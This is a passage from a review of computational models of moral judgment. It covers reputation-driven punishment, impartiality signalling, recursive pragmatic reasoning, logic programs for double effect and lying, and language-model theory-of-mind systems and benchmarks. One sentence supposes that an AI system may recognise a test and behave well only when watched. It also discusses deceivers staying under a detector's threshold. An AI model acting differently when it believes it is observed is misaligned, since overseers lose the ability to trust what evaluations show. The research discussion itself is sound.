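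To calculate the last term, the punisher imagines an audience that sees her action and uses inverse planning to infer how much she cares about each direct effect. This imagined audience assumes she is not thinking about her reputation. Radkani and colleagues focus on punishers who want to look unselfish, but the same method could cover those who want to look fearsome or caring.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all potential punishers are unselfish and weight their own costs and gains at 0.2, while the other half are selfish and weight them at 1. Punishing has a social benefit of 1, which both types value fully. The softmax parameter is 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the example leaves out the effect on the target.

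If punishing costs the punisher 2, it is worth 0.6 to the unselfish type and −1 to the selfish type. Without an audience, the unselfish type punishes 65 percent of the time and the selfish type 27 percent. The imagined audience is therefore 71 percent sure that someone who punishes is unselfish, and 33 percent sure that someone who does nothing is. If reputation has a weight of 3, this difference of 0.38 adds about 1.14 to the value of punishing, and the selfish type then punishes 53 percent of the time.

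A reward has the opposite effect. If punishing pays 2, the audience suspects anyone who does it of wanting the money, so both types punish less when someone is watching:

| Direct effect on the punisher | Unselfish type, unwatched | Unselfish type, watched | Selfish type, unwatched | Selfish type, watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2 | 65% | 85% | 27% | 53% |
| Pays 2 | 80% | 59% | 95% | 88% |

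If people care enough about their reputation, they can become more likely to punish when it costs them and less likely when it pays. With a weight of 6 on reputation, the average chance of punishing across the two types is 73 percent when punishing is free, 86 percent when it costs 2 and 52 percent when it pays 2. A very large reward outweighs the embarrassment, and the average rises to 94 percent when punishing pays 20.

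Radkani and colleagues compared their model with experiments from three earlier papers. In the first, by Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, people could spend up to 45 cents to punish someone who had divided money unfairly with a stranger. They then played a game in which another participant, the investor, had to decide whether to trust them with money. People punished more often and more heavily when the investor was watching.

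Jillian Jordan and David Rand found the same effect of an audience. They also let some people pay to help a stranger before deciding whether to punish. With an audience watching, people who had this chance punished less than those who did not. The model explains this by using what the audience learned from the first decision as the audience's prior for the second. In the example above, suppose that helping also costs 2 and does as much good as punishing. A selfish person whom the audience has already seen helping then punishes 49 percent of the time instead of 53 percent, because punishing does less to improve the audience's opinion of her.

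The third paper, by Tage Rai, tested how rewards affect people's willingness to punish. People were less likely to punish an unfair stranger if they would receive a small payment for doing so. In another study, people imagined punishing a co-worker for insider trading. A small reward made them less willing to punish than no reward, but a very large one restored their willingness.

The model reproduces all these patterns, but Radkani and colleagues chose its parameter values for each experiment instead of fitting them to the data. For example, they gave reputation a low weight for Rai's first study and a high weight for the study about co-workers. They therefore showed that one mechanism can produce all the patterns, but did not test how accurately it predicts the size of each effect. They also found no experiment that varied only how much people had to sacrifice to punish. Such an experiment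 would test the model's most distinctive prediction, that people may punish more when doing so requires a greater sacrifice.

### Punishment as teaching

A punisher may also want to teach the target something. In 2019, Mark Ho and colleagues argued that people who teach with rewards and punishments use them as communication, not as reinforcement. The difference matters when a parent praises a toddler for each step towards the door. A toddler who only wanted praise could keep earning it by stepping back and then forwards again, while one who understood why the parent was praising those steps would walk to the door.

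Such teaching is more efficient when both sides assume that the punisher is trying to teach, according to Radkani and colleagues, who cite this work and a 2021 study by Arunima Sarin and colleagues. The teaching can fail if the target doesn't make that assumption. Cushman gives the example of someone who stops speaking to a partner, which works as a sanction only if the partner recognises it as one.

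Punishing to teach others that an act is wrong can also conflict with protecting one's reputation. A harsh punishment may show strong disapproval of the act but make the punisher look callous. A punisher who worries about this may choose a milder punishment than she thinks the offence deserves, and an observer who doesn't allow for that worry will underestimate how wrong she thinks the offence was.

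### Wasting money to look impartial

People who hand out rewards face similar pressures. In *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments*, Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum (2017) asked 89 people to imagine dividing bonuses between two employees. They could give one employee $1,000 and the other $100, or give both the same amount, which varied. When the employees were equally deserving, almost half preferred giving both nothing to giving unequal bonuses. Over 75 percent preferred giving both $100, although the unequal option would have given one employee $900 more and the other no less.

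One explanation is that people dislike unequal outcomes. Another is that they don't want anyone to think they have a favourite. The model includes both motives:

U(a) = total value of the bonuses − w₁ × inequity − w₂ × P(partial | a)

Inequity measures how far the bonuses depart from what each employee deserves. P(partial | a) is the probability that an observer who sees the choice would conclude that the decision-maker favours one employee. In the fitted model, certainty that an observer will see favouritism counts against an option as much as losing $1,350 in bonuses, which is more than the $1,100 that the unequal option pays out.

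A second experiment helped to separate the two explanations by letting 54 participants flip a coin to decide who got the $1,000. The outcome would be just as unequal, but nobody could blame the decision-maker for favouritism. When the equal option was $100 or less, participants now flipped the coin and no longer wasted the money. A separate group judged that people who flipped the coin weren't partial to either employee.

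Across both experiments, the model explained 93 percent of the variance in answers not used to fit it, compared with 74 percent for a version without the concern about favouritism. However, the choices were hypothetical, and nobody was watching the participants make them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be protecting their self-image rather than signalling to others.

Wanting to look impartial can make people's decisions less fair. When one employee had a better work evaluation, most participants gave that employee the larger bonus, but observers still thought the people who gave equal bonuses were the least partial. A manager who cared only about looking impartial might therefore underpay her best worker. The model also implies that people will favour their friends more when the favouritism is harder to detect.

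### When observers take the act at face value

The imagined audience in the punishment model mistakenly interprets a watched punisher as if she were unwatched. In the example where punishing costs 2 and reputation has a weight of 3, this audience is 71 percent sure that anyone who punishes is unselfish. The correct figure is 61 percent, because selfish people punish more often when watched than the audience expects. If reputation has a weight of 6, the correct figure is only 55 percent, and an observer learns very little about the punisher from seeing the punishment.

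An audience can make a failure to act stronger evidence of bad motives, even though it makes a good act weaker evidence of good motives. Someone who passes up a costly punishment without an audience has a 33 percent chance of being unselfish. With an audience and a reputation weight of 3, the chance falls to 24 percent, because she had an extra reason to punish and still didn't.

An agent can also make itself look well-intentioned by choosing when to act. A bystander who wants the man on the side track dead could wait until five people are in danger on the main track. If he then throws the switch, the 2015 model of Hank gives only about a 5 percent chance that he meant to kill the man, because it assumes that he didn't choose the situation.

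Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect an agent who manages her image to behave much like a good person as long as others can see and interpret what she does. The good behaviour should disappear when she thinks nobody is watching, or when her choice is too ambiguous to damage her reputation. An observer should therefore give more weight to what people do when they believe they are alone, and to what an AI system does when it believes it is in real use, since it may recognise a test. Such evidence is hard to get, because people often act as if they have an audience even when an experimenter promises anonymity. For this reason, Radkani and colleagues give reputation a small weight even when the experiment mentions no observer.

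### What further steps of reasoning add

An observer can correct the mistake by allowing for the punisher's concern with reputation. The punisher can then anticipate this more sceptical observer, who can anticipate that in turn. In the example, anticipating a naive observer raises the selfish type's chance of punishing from 27 to 53.5 percent. Anticipating the sceptical observer lowers it only slightly, to 52.8 percent, and further steps hardly change it.

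However, the sceptical observer needs to know how much punishers care about their reputation. If she overestimates this, she will undervalue decent people. For example, if she assumes a weight of 6 when the true weight is 3, she will be 55 percent sure that a punisher is unselfish when she should be 61 percent sure.

Extra rounds of reasoning also make little difference to how the listener interprets "blue". The listener's belief that the speaker means the blue square rises from 0.60 to 0.64 with a second round and 0.65 with a third, and it can never exceed 0.67. A single round with α at 1.32 also gives 0.64. A researcher who sees only the 0.64 can't tell whether the listener did a second round or thought the speaker was choosing words more carefully. Scontras and colleagues report that this problem arises generally when estimating how many rounds people use.

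Further reasoning can make communication worse. Suppose there are two objects, each with its own word, but the words are so vague that a literal listener is only 80 percent sure of the right object. With α at 2, two rounds of reasoning raise the listener's certainty to 94 and then 99.6 percent. With α at 0.5, they lower it to 67 and then 59 percent. The listener correctly expects a careless speaker and so is less certain, the speaker expects this lower certainty, and each round adds more noise.

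Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, explain why this happens. They prove that each round of reasoning increases, or at least never reduces, this quantity:

randomness of the speaker's choices + α × expected utility

When α is low, the speaker can increase the sum by choosing words less carefully, even though this reduces expected utility. More recursion therefore does not always help, contrary to a common belief. Simulations gave that belief some support, as did a comparison by Yuan and colleagues. *Limits to the Rational Production of Discourse Connectives* reports that the comparison found models became more accurate as they included more levels. These findings can be consistent with the result for low α, since extra levels help under some settings and hurt under others.

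### How many steps people take

The "blue" puzzle is harder for people than the arithmetic suggests. A listener who imagines a speaker choosing at random between true words has no reason to prefer the blue square to the blue circle, because two words fit each object. To give the square a probability of 0.60, she has to imagine a speaker who is thinking about a listener. The puzzle is easier without the word "square". A random speaker would then always say "blue" for the blue square but only half the time for the blue circle, so the listener could prefer the square without imagining a speaker who thinks about listeners.

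In Frank and Goodman's original experiment, people's answers to such puzzles seemed to match the model's predictions almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. But only one in 12 of the puzzles needed the harder kind of reasoning. Sikos and colleagues later collected new answers to the same mix of puzzles for *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, which Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) describe in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*. The full model did not fit significantly better than a literal listener who also took into account which objects people were likely to mention. In studies where people see only a few puzzles, their answers to the hard ones are often close to chance.

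People do somewhat better with practice. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave 51 people 66 puzzles each. On average, participants chose the expected object in 77 percent of the easier puzzles and 57 percent of the harder ones. They fell into three fairly distinct groups. Franke and Degen estimated that about 30 percent were literal listeners, 56 percent imagined a literal speaker, and 14 percent imagined a speaker who was thinking about a listener.

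These figures may reflect effort as well as ability. Duff and colleagues propose that people start with a simple strategy and try a more demanding one only when experience suggests it will help. In a preregistered experiment, people who were more persistent in solving another task also did better at the word puzzles. Some of their detailed predictions didn't match the data, but the result suggests that a listener who answers literally in a short game could reason further if she had cause to.

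People also interpret a speaker's words according to how well they think the speaker can reason, as *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) found by comparing child and adult speakers. A moral observer could similarly take a small child's public kindness at face value and be more careful with a politician's.

Research on strategic games points to similarly shallow reasoning. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of computer models, reports an estimate by Colin Camerer and colleagues that people reason about 1.5 levels deep on average. It also describes artificial players of rock-paper-scissors and a negotiation game that gained no significant benefit from reasoning more than two levels deep. These findings don't directly measure how moral observers reason, and the experiments that Radkani and colleagues reproduce concern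 people's decisions to punish, not what observers conclude about them. But if observers usually stop after one or two levels, an agent who reasons one level deeper can mislead them.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that an observer that reasons to a fixed depth can't, in general, correctly infer the intentions of someone who reasons more deeply, because it has no accurate model of that person. Reasoning more carefully with the model it has doesn't solve this. The observer may still notice that the other person's behaviour doesn't match its expectations. The agent they propose checks for such mismatches and, when it finds one, stops relying on its inferences and acts defensively, for example by quitting a game even if that leaves it worse off.

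In simulations of two games, this threat reduced exploitation and led to more equal outcomes. A deceiver who knows about the detector can try to stay below its threshold, but this limits how much she can take. However, a detector that is too sensitive will find deception everywhere, and Alon and colleagues suggest that something similar may contribute to conspiratorial thinking.

An observer of the costly punishments could use the same method. If she assumed that nobody cared about reputation, she would expect 46 people in 100 to punish. If people actually had a reputation weight of 3, she would see about 69 punish. She could conclude that her model was missing something, but she wouldn't know which of the 69 were selfish.

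## Programs and language models as moral observers

An engineer building a program that judges a person's action has to decide how the program will get information about that person's mind. The engineer can enter the person's beliefs and intentions by hand, have the program infer them from a story, or give the whole story to a language model (a system trained to predict text) and ask for a verdict.

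| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program | Beliefs, causal rules and often intentions, all in symbols | A verdict that follows from the inputs | Someone has to know the agent's mind already |
| Bayesian inference with a language model | A story in ordinary words and a question about someone's mind | Probabilities for beliefs or goals | Missing or badly weighted hypotheses, and no verdict |
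| Language model asked directly | A story and a question | A rating or a label | The answer doesn't show how the model reached it |

### Logic programs that start from the agent's mind

HERA, which Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented in 2017, checks a robot's options against moral principles. For each action, a modeller lists the consequences, rates how good or bad they are, writes equations for what causes what, and states which consequences the agent intends. To apply the principle of double effect, HERA checks conditions much like Mikhail's four, except that the third forbids any harm as a means to the good.

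Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord published *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* the same year. Their conditions are similar but written in a richer logic, with operators for what an agent believes, knows, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tries to prove that the act meets every condition. They applied this method to trolley cases.

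The 2015 permissibility model estimates what Hank intended from the layout of the tracks, whereas these programs require the intention as an input. Their advantage is that anyone can follow each step, so a wrong verdict must come from a wrong rule or a wrong input. But the modeller may settle the hardest question before the program runs. Although HERA can compute whether a harm is a means, its answer in the loop case still depends on whether the modeller treats the hit and the death as one event.

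*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from what people do to what they say. Its main example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, so he says "the cemetery" to mislead them. But Ramon has moved to the cemetery, where the soldiers find and kill him.

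The story resembles a case that Benjamin Constant and Immanuel Kant disputed in the 1790s. Constant argued that a murderer looking for his victim has no right to the truth. Kant replied that the duty not to lie has no exceptions, and that a liar is responsible for any harm that follows.

The program keeps one list of what Pablo believes and another of what is true. Pablo thinks the soldiers would believe him if he named the house, the cemetery or Madrid. In fact they wouldn't believe Madrid. The main causal rules, put into words, are:

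- If Pablo names a place and the soldiers find it credible, they search it.
- If they search the place where Ramon is, they kill him.
- If they search a place where Ramon isn't, they harm Pablo, unless he has escaped.
- If they go to search Madrid and Pablo tries to escape, he succeeds.

A killing has a utility of −4 and a harm −3. Here is the derivation for "the cemetery":

1. Pablo doesn't believe that Ramon is at the cemetery, so the statement is dishonest. It is also true, which makes it what Icard and colleagues call an erroneous lie.
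2. Applied to Pablo's beliefs, the rules predict that the soldiers will search the cemetery, find nobody and harm him. The expected total is −3.
3. Applied to the facts, the same rules predict that they will find Ramon and kill him. The actual total is −4.
4. Had Pablo told the truth as he saw it, he would have expected the soldiers to kill Ramon at the house, for a total of −4.
5. Kant's rule forbids the lie because it is dishonest. One version of Constant's rule excuses it because the soldiers are murderers, and another excuses it because Pablo expected honesty to turn out worse (−4 against −3).

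Working through the rules for his other answers gives these results:

| Pablo's answer | Expected total | Actual total | Kant | Constant, either version | Best expected result | Best actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family's house | −4 | −3 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| The cemetery | −3 | −4 | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Madrid, followed by escape | 0 | −3 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

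Naming the house breaks both Kant's and Constant's rules because Pablo expects it to get Ramon killed. It passes in the last column only because Ramon had moved. The Madrid lie has an actual total of −3 because the soldiers don't believe Pablo and harm him.

The verdicts are only as reliable as the labels in the input. In one variant, Pablo is talking to a good friend who has a private motive to kill Ramon, and the modeller removes the fact that the listener is a murderer. The first version of Constant's rule then forbids the lie, even though Ramon is in the same danger as before. The second version still permits it.

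Icard and colleagues say that adapting the framework to a new moral situation means changing the parameters, not the rules. But both of their variants use the same story, and the rule about escaping contains the name Madrid. A story about a hospital would need its own causal rules.

The program doesn't represent what Pablo wants either. The utilities measure how bad the results are, not how much he cares about them. Every verdict would be the same if he named Madrid only to save himself and had no interest in Ramon. The framework uses "intention" to mean whether a speaker believes what he says, and it doesn't represent an intention to deceive. It also treats anything Pablo doesn't believe as something he thinks is false, so it can't distinguish a liar from someone who is guessing.

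Icard and colleagues checked the program's verdicts against philosophical analyses of lying, not against ordinary people's judgments. So their results show that the program applies the rules correctly, but not that an observer who heard about Pablo would apply the same rules.

### Letting a language model supply the parts

A Bayesian observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions, but someone still has to list the possible beliefs and goals and say how probable each action would be under each of them. Researchers could do this by hand for mazes and food trucks. A language model can help with stories in ordinary language, which may involve almost any belief or goal.

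Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the whole process. The name refers to theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what other people believe and want. One of their examples is Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. While she isn't looking, a monkey gets in and damages them. She then starts to arrange a bouquet with the roses, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM proceeds as follows:

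1. **Read the story.** A language model extracts what an onlooker could observe, such as the state of the roses and Kavya's actions, and puts it in order.
2. **Propose variables.** The language model suggests the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question. For Kavya, these are what she observed and what she believes.
3. **Generate hypotheses.** It suggests a few values for each variable, for example that she saw the damage or that she didn't. The program drops the very unlikely ones.
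4. **Estimate likelihoods.** The language model estimates each conditional probability, such as how likely Kavya would be to believe the roses were fresh if she hadn't seen the damage. The program combines these estimates with Bayes' rule.
5. **Revise the model.** If the result is too uncertain, the program tries adding another variable. If that doesn't help enough, it takes in an earlier moment of the story.

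To decide whether to revise, AutoToM calculates a score:

score = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The program accepts an answer once the score reaches −0.693. The first model of Kavya gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh, and a score of −0.733, which is too low to accept. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and takes her action into account. She would be unlikely to use roses she thought were ruined, so the probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

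Starting with the latest moment can save a lot of work. In another example, Mark is looking for a salmon and opens one kitchen cabinet after another before reaching for the microwave. The story has 23 steps, but the last one is enough. If Mark wants a salmon and is about to open the microwave, he probably thinks there is one inside, and AutoToM gives this a probability of 0.998.

The threshold is not very strict, since with two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM can stop once it gives one answer a probability of about 67 percent. A more serious problem is that a more confident answer scores higher whether or not it is right. In the earlier trolley example with a highly reliable agent, allowing for the possibility that the agent had misread the tracks lowered the probability of malice from 94 to 49 percent. By AutoToM's formula, the model without that possibility scores about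 −0.25 and the one with it about −0.73. AutoToM would leave out the agent's beliefs unless the language model had included them from the start, because adding them makes the answer less certain. In moral cases, the variable left out will often be the one that would excuse the agent.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the language model and tested the program on five sets of questions about stories and videos. These are the percentages of correct answers:

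| Benchmark | What it asks about | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where characters think objects are | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | Beliefs and goals of someone searching a home | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | Beliefs and social goals of several people | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 |
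| Average | | 63.4 | 80.9 |

A version in which the researchers specified the variables averaged 82.7, so choosing them automatically reduces accuracy only slightly. AutoToM's average fell to 72.0 when it had to use the same set of variables for every question, and to 68.7 when it was limited to the last moment of each story.

AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o was largest for long searches and for nested beliefs. On questions about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks, and so on through four characters, AutoToM got 55 percent right and GPT-4o 25 percent. AutoToM's extra processing can also lead to mistakes on easy questions. On ToMi questions about where an object really was, GPT-4o was always right and AutoToM was right 93 percent of the time.

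Zhang and colleagues report three kinds of error. The language model sometimes proposes hypotheses irrelevant to the question, it can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and the program may fail to add an important variable. AutoToM is also slow, averaging about 30 calls to the language model per question. Since GPT-4o dates from 2024, AutoToM's advantage over a current model asked directly may be smaller.

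*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents LAIP, a program that always uses a list of hypotheses about what the agent prefers, whereas AutoToM selects which kinds of mental state to include. Either a language model or the researchers write the list, and the language model then predicts what the agent would do under each hypothesis. When the agent acts, LAIP updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule.

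The first test resembles the food-truck study. An agent passes an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, goes far enough to see whether the Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it was open, the same walk suggests no clear preference.

Given 20 hypotheses, LAIP with GPT-4o assigned a probability of 48.4 percent to the Japanese-then-Chinese ordering when the restaurant was closed and 0.3 percent when it was open. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave 1.2 and 1.9 percent, respectively. Two common methods of prompting a model to reason in stages did little better, and raised the probability that the agent liked Chinese food best, presumably because the agent ended up eating it.

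In a second study with ten routes, LAIP's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer when GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods. LAIP uses ordinary arithmetic to calculate the posterior from the likelihoods. With this method, all seven language models gave results that correlated significantly with the ideal observer's, but only three did when the models calculated the posterior themselves. Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers for these routes, so they infer from earlier studies of similar tasks that people would agree.

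Human scores do exist for 300 MMToM-QA questions about what someone is looking for in a home. LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5 percent correctly, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 percent for people. But when the person searching had a false belief about where things were, LAIP got 46.6 percent right and people got 76.7 percent. This weakness is worrying in a moral observer because a false belief often gives an agent an excuse.

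LAIP did better than the language model alone when people had little choice. In one story, Carol wants to learn what food her colleague Alice likes by watching four of her meals. On three occasions Alice eats something plain because she is ill or nothing better is available, and on the fourth she chooses Thai food. LAIP gave a total probability of 37.1 percent to the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian food. The language model alone gave them 4.7 percent and put 62.2 percent on plain or comforting food. A moral observer needs to make the same kind of inference to avoid blaming someone who had no reasonable alternative.

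Neither team tested its program on moral judgments. AutoToM's benchmarks cover beliefs, goals and actions, and LAIP's tests cover preferences and goals. Neither program has a variable for norms or a step that separates intended outcomes from side effects, so both would need more parts to distinguish Thomson's loop case from her side-track case.

An engineer could add those parts by passing the program's probabilities to a permissibility rule, but errors in those probabilities would affect the verdict. If a badly estimated likelihood raised the probability of intended harm from 20 to 40 percent, that change alone would lower permissibility by 0.27 in the 2015 formula.

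### Asking a language model for the verdict

A language model can produce a moral verdict without extra parts, since it will answer almost any question. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues compared such verdicts with people's in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024). They had a language model turn causal diagrams of dilemmas into stories. Each of the 50 scenarios had eight versions, which varied in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act.

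The researchers asked people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 how permissible the behaviour was and whether the agent intended the harm. Both people and models rated the behaviour as less permissible and the harm as more intended when the harm was a means to an end, and also when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or stood by made no clear difference. Both models are now several generations old, but the design is still useful because it varies the causal role of the harm within a single scenario.

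*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models, but it asks for different verdicts. It puts 7,639 questions in English and Chinese to 32 language models. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the workers are injured. The model has to rate each of the three people's responsibility and blame as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

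Other stories came from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two experts in social psychology labelled every question. They agreed 86.8 percent of the time, and the benchmark includes only the questions they agreed on.

The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same label as the experts 58.0 percent of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. Random guessing among four labels would match them 25 percent of the time. Grok-4.3 also ranked the people within each story in roughly the same order as the experts, with an average rank correlation of 0.627. Among the 23 open models, larger ones tended to agree with the experts more.

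Most models matched the experts' exact labels more often for responsibility than for blame, but they ranked people more accurately by blame than by responsibility. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model can identify who deserves more blame without giving a particular excuse the right weight. The levels are also partly conventional, so a model may reason well about the general and still choose "medium" where the experts chose "low".

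The benchmark is of little use for studying double effect. It has no questions about permissibility, and it defines intention as deliberately performing the action, whatever the agent hoped to achieve. By that definition, the bystanders in the loop and side-track cases both act intentionally, and so does Knobe's chairman in both stories. Two experts also aren't a sample of the public, and removing the questions they disagreed on probably left the clearer cases.

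### Hidden roles and taught reasoning

In many of these stories the narrator says what each person knew, so the model only has to decide how much that knowledge matters. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a party game in which nobody reveals what each player knows. Six language-model players each receive a secret word. Five get the same word, such as "banana", and the spy gets a different one, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is, so even the spy must work out their own role. Each player describes their word in one sentence without contradicting it, then everyone votes to remove a player. The spy wins if they survive until two players remain, or if three votes in a row are tied.

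Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player. The simplest reasons directly from the descriptions to decide its vote. The second guesses everyone's role, including its own, and uses those guesses to choose what to say and how to vote. The third also uses a theorem prover to check whether the other players' descriptions fit its own word. The third won 17.08 percent of its games as the spy. The reported improvements imply that the second won about 13.7 percent and the first about 9.6 percent.

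Guessing roles explicitly seems to help, but the win rate depends on several skills. A spy has to infer its own role and write a description that doesn't reveal it. If players removed one another at random, the spy would reach the last two in a third of games. Even the best players did worse than that as the spy, presumably because their descriptions gave the others useful clues. Quan and colleagues treat a player's role as its intention, but a role is much simpler than the plan behind a real action, and the game involves no moral judgment.

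Researchers have also tried to teach models the steps between a situation and a verdict. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* that models trained to go directly from situation to verdict don't generalise well, because people can express the same moral point in many ways. Their training examples instead identify the actions that a remark mentions, the likely consequences, the moral values at stake and the speaker's attitude. For instance, if a remark encourages war, the model should disagree with it, because war leads to civilian deaths, which violate the value of care.

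They call this pragmatic inference. The language model identifies which norm a remark supports or breaks, but it doesn't infer why the speaker chose those words for that audience, as the rational speech act model does.

Liu and colleagues took their data from a collection of questions and replies that people had labelled "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", keeping the 26 percent for which every annotator chose the same label. An existing DeepSeek model, asked directly, scored only 0.466 on these uncontroversial moral judgments. Liu and colleagues report that training smaller models on the intermediate steps substantially improved their performance on new cases.

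Training a model on written explanations may improve its verdicts, but it is weak evidence that the steps the model writes produce those verdicts. To create the training examples, the researchers gave a language model the correct verdict and asked it to explain why that verdict was right. A model trained on such explanations could learn to write a plausible justification for a verdict it reached some other way.

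### The side-effect effect after fine-tuning

Training can also change whether a model says someone acted intentionally. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the side-effect effect in models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They compared the pretrained version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, with the fine-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

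The models read 80 short stories like the one about Knobe's chairman. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Half the stories have a bad side effect and half a good one. The researchers collected 283 answers per story from each model, to match the number of people in an earlier study.

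The pretrained models gave largely overlapping intentionality ratings for good and bad effects. All three fine-tuned models rated bad effects as more intentional than good ones, and Gemma showed the largest gap. Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the fine-tuned models' activity, one layer at a time, with activity from the pretrained versions. Doing this at a single critical layer eliminated the gap.

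Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces a human bias that researchers can locate and remove. But a pretrained model may give similar ratings for good and bad effects because it doesn't treat the question as something to answer and so hardly responds to the story. Researchers could test this by comparing its ratings when Bill knows about the danger and when he doesn't. If those ratings are also the same, the model isn't an unbiased judge of intention, and copying its activity into another model might remove more than a bias.

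Whether the effect is a bias also depends on why people show it. If Uttich and Lombrozo are right that breaking a norm is better evidence of someone's attitude than following one, a model that treats the two stories alike may be ignoring useful evidence. Someone who wants models to answer as people do would count showing the effect as a success, while someone who wants them to apply one definition of intention to every case would count it as a failure.

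### Telling imitation from inference

A language model could match people's answers without working out what the agent believed or wanted. Its training text almost certainly includes Thomson's and Knobe's stories and accounts of how people respond to them. Even with an unfamiliar story, it might rely on rules of thumb, such as giving more blame to anyone who "knew" than to anyone who "didn't realise".

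Such cues can be enough to match some of the experts' judgments. Yu and colleagues trained mBERT, a fairly small text classifier, on their labels. It matched the experts 43.5 percent of the time on responsibility, about as often as the language model Gemma3-4B (43.1 percent), and 31.6 percent of the time on blame, close to Llama3.1-8B (33.2 percent). A score in that range is therefore not evidence that a model reasons about minds. Gelpí and colleagues cite studies from 2023, by Tomer Ullman and by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which small changes to familiar theory-of-mind puzzles made language models fail. Newer models may be less fragile, but a high score on the standard puzzles can't show whether they are.

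A better test keeps the behaviour the same and changes a fact that should alter its meaning. In the example of the closed Japanese restaurant, the agent takes the same route and eats the same meal whether or not the restaurant is open, so a model that judges only by where the agent ends up will give the same answer both times. GPT-4o on its own gave nearly the same answer both times, while LAIP gave very different answers, as it should.

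For moral cases, it would help to add a fact whose tone suggests the wrong judgment, such as that Jenny burned her own fingers the same way last week. This sounds sympathetic, so a model that responds to tone might assign her less blame. But it shows that she knew about the heat, which makes it more likely that she wanted to burn her partner. A model that makes this inference should assign her more blame and, if asked, answer that she probably expected the burn.

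Asking a model several questions about the same agent can also reveal that it gives the usual answer without a consistent picture of the agent's mind. On the side-side track, someone who judges throwing the first switch permissible because the agent means to save everyone should also expect the agent to throw the second switch. If a model judges the first switch permissible but predicts that the agent will leave the trolley heading for the five, its verdict can't have depended on the agent's plan to save everyone. But consistent answers wouldn't prove that the verdict came from inferring that plan.

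Researchers can examine the internal activity of an open model. Yu and colleagues did this with five models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. They recorded the activity in each layer just before the model gave its label, and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from this activity whether, for example, the agent had acted deliberately. At least for the stories they had constructed themselves, they tested the probes on types of story left out of the training. In the three larger models, the probes approached 90 percent accuracy for deliberate action and for a duty to prevent harm, compared with 50 percent by chance. In most layers of those models, the probes also did better than a classifier that used only the words of the story.

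A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models used it, Yu and colleagues pushed each model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with a factor such as deliberate action, or in the opposite direction, and checked whether the verdict changed as psychological theories of blame predict. It did for deliberate action and duty in all five models, at points 60 and 80 percent of the way through the layers. Pushing in a random direction had less effect. The results for foreknowledge, free choice and control over the outcome varied from model to model.

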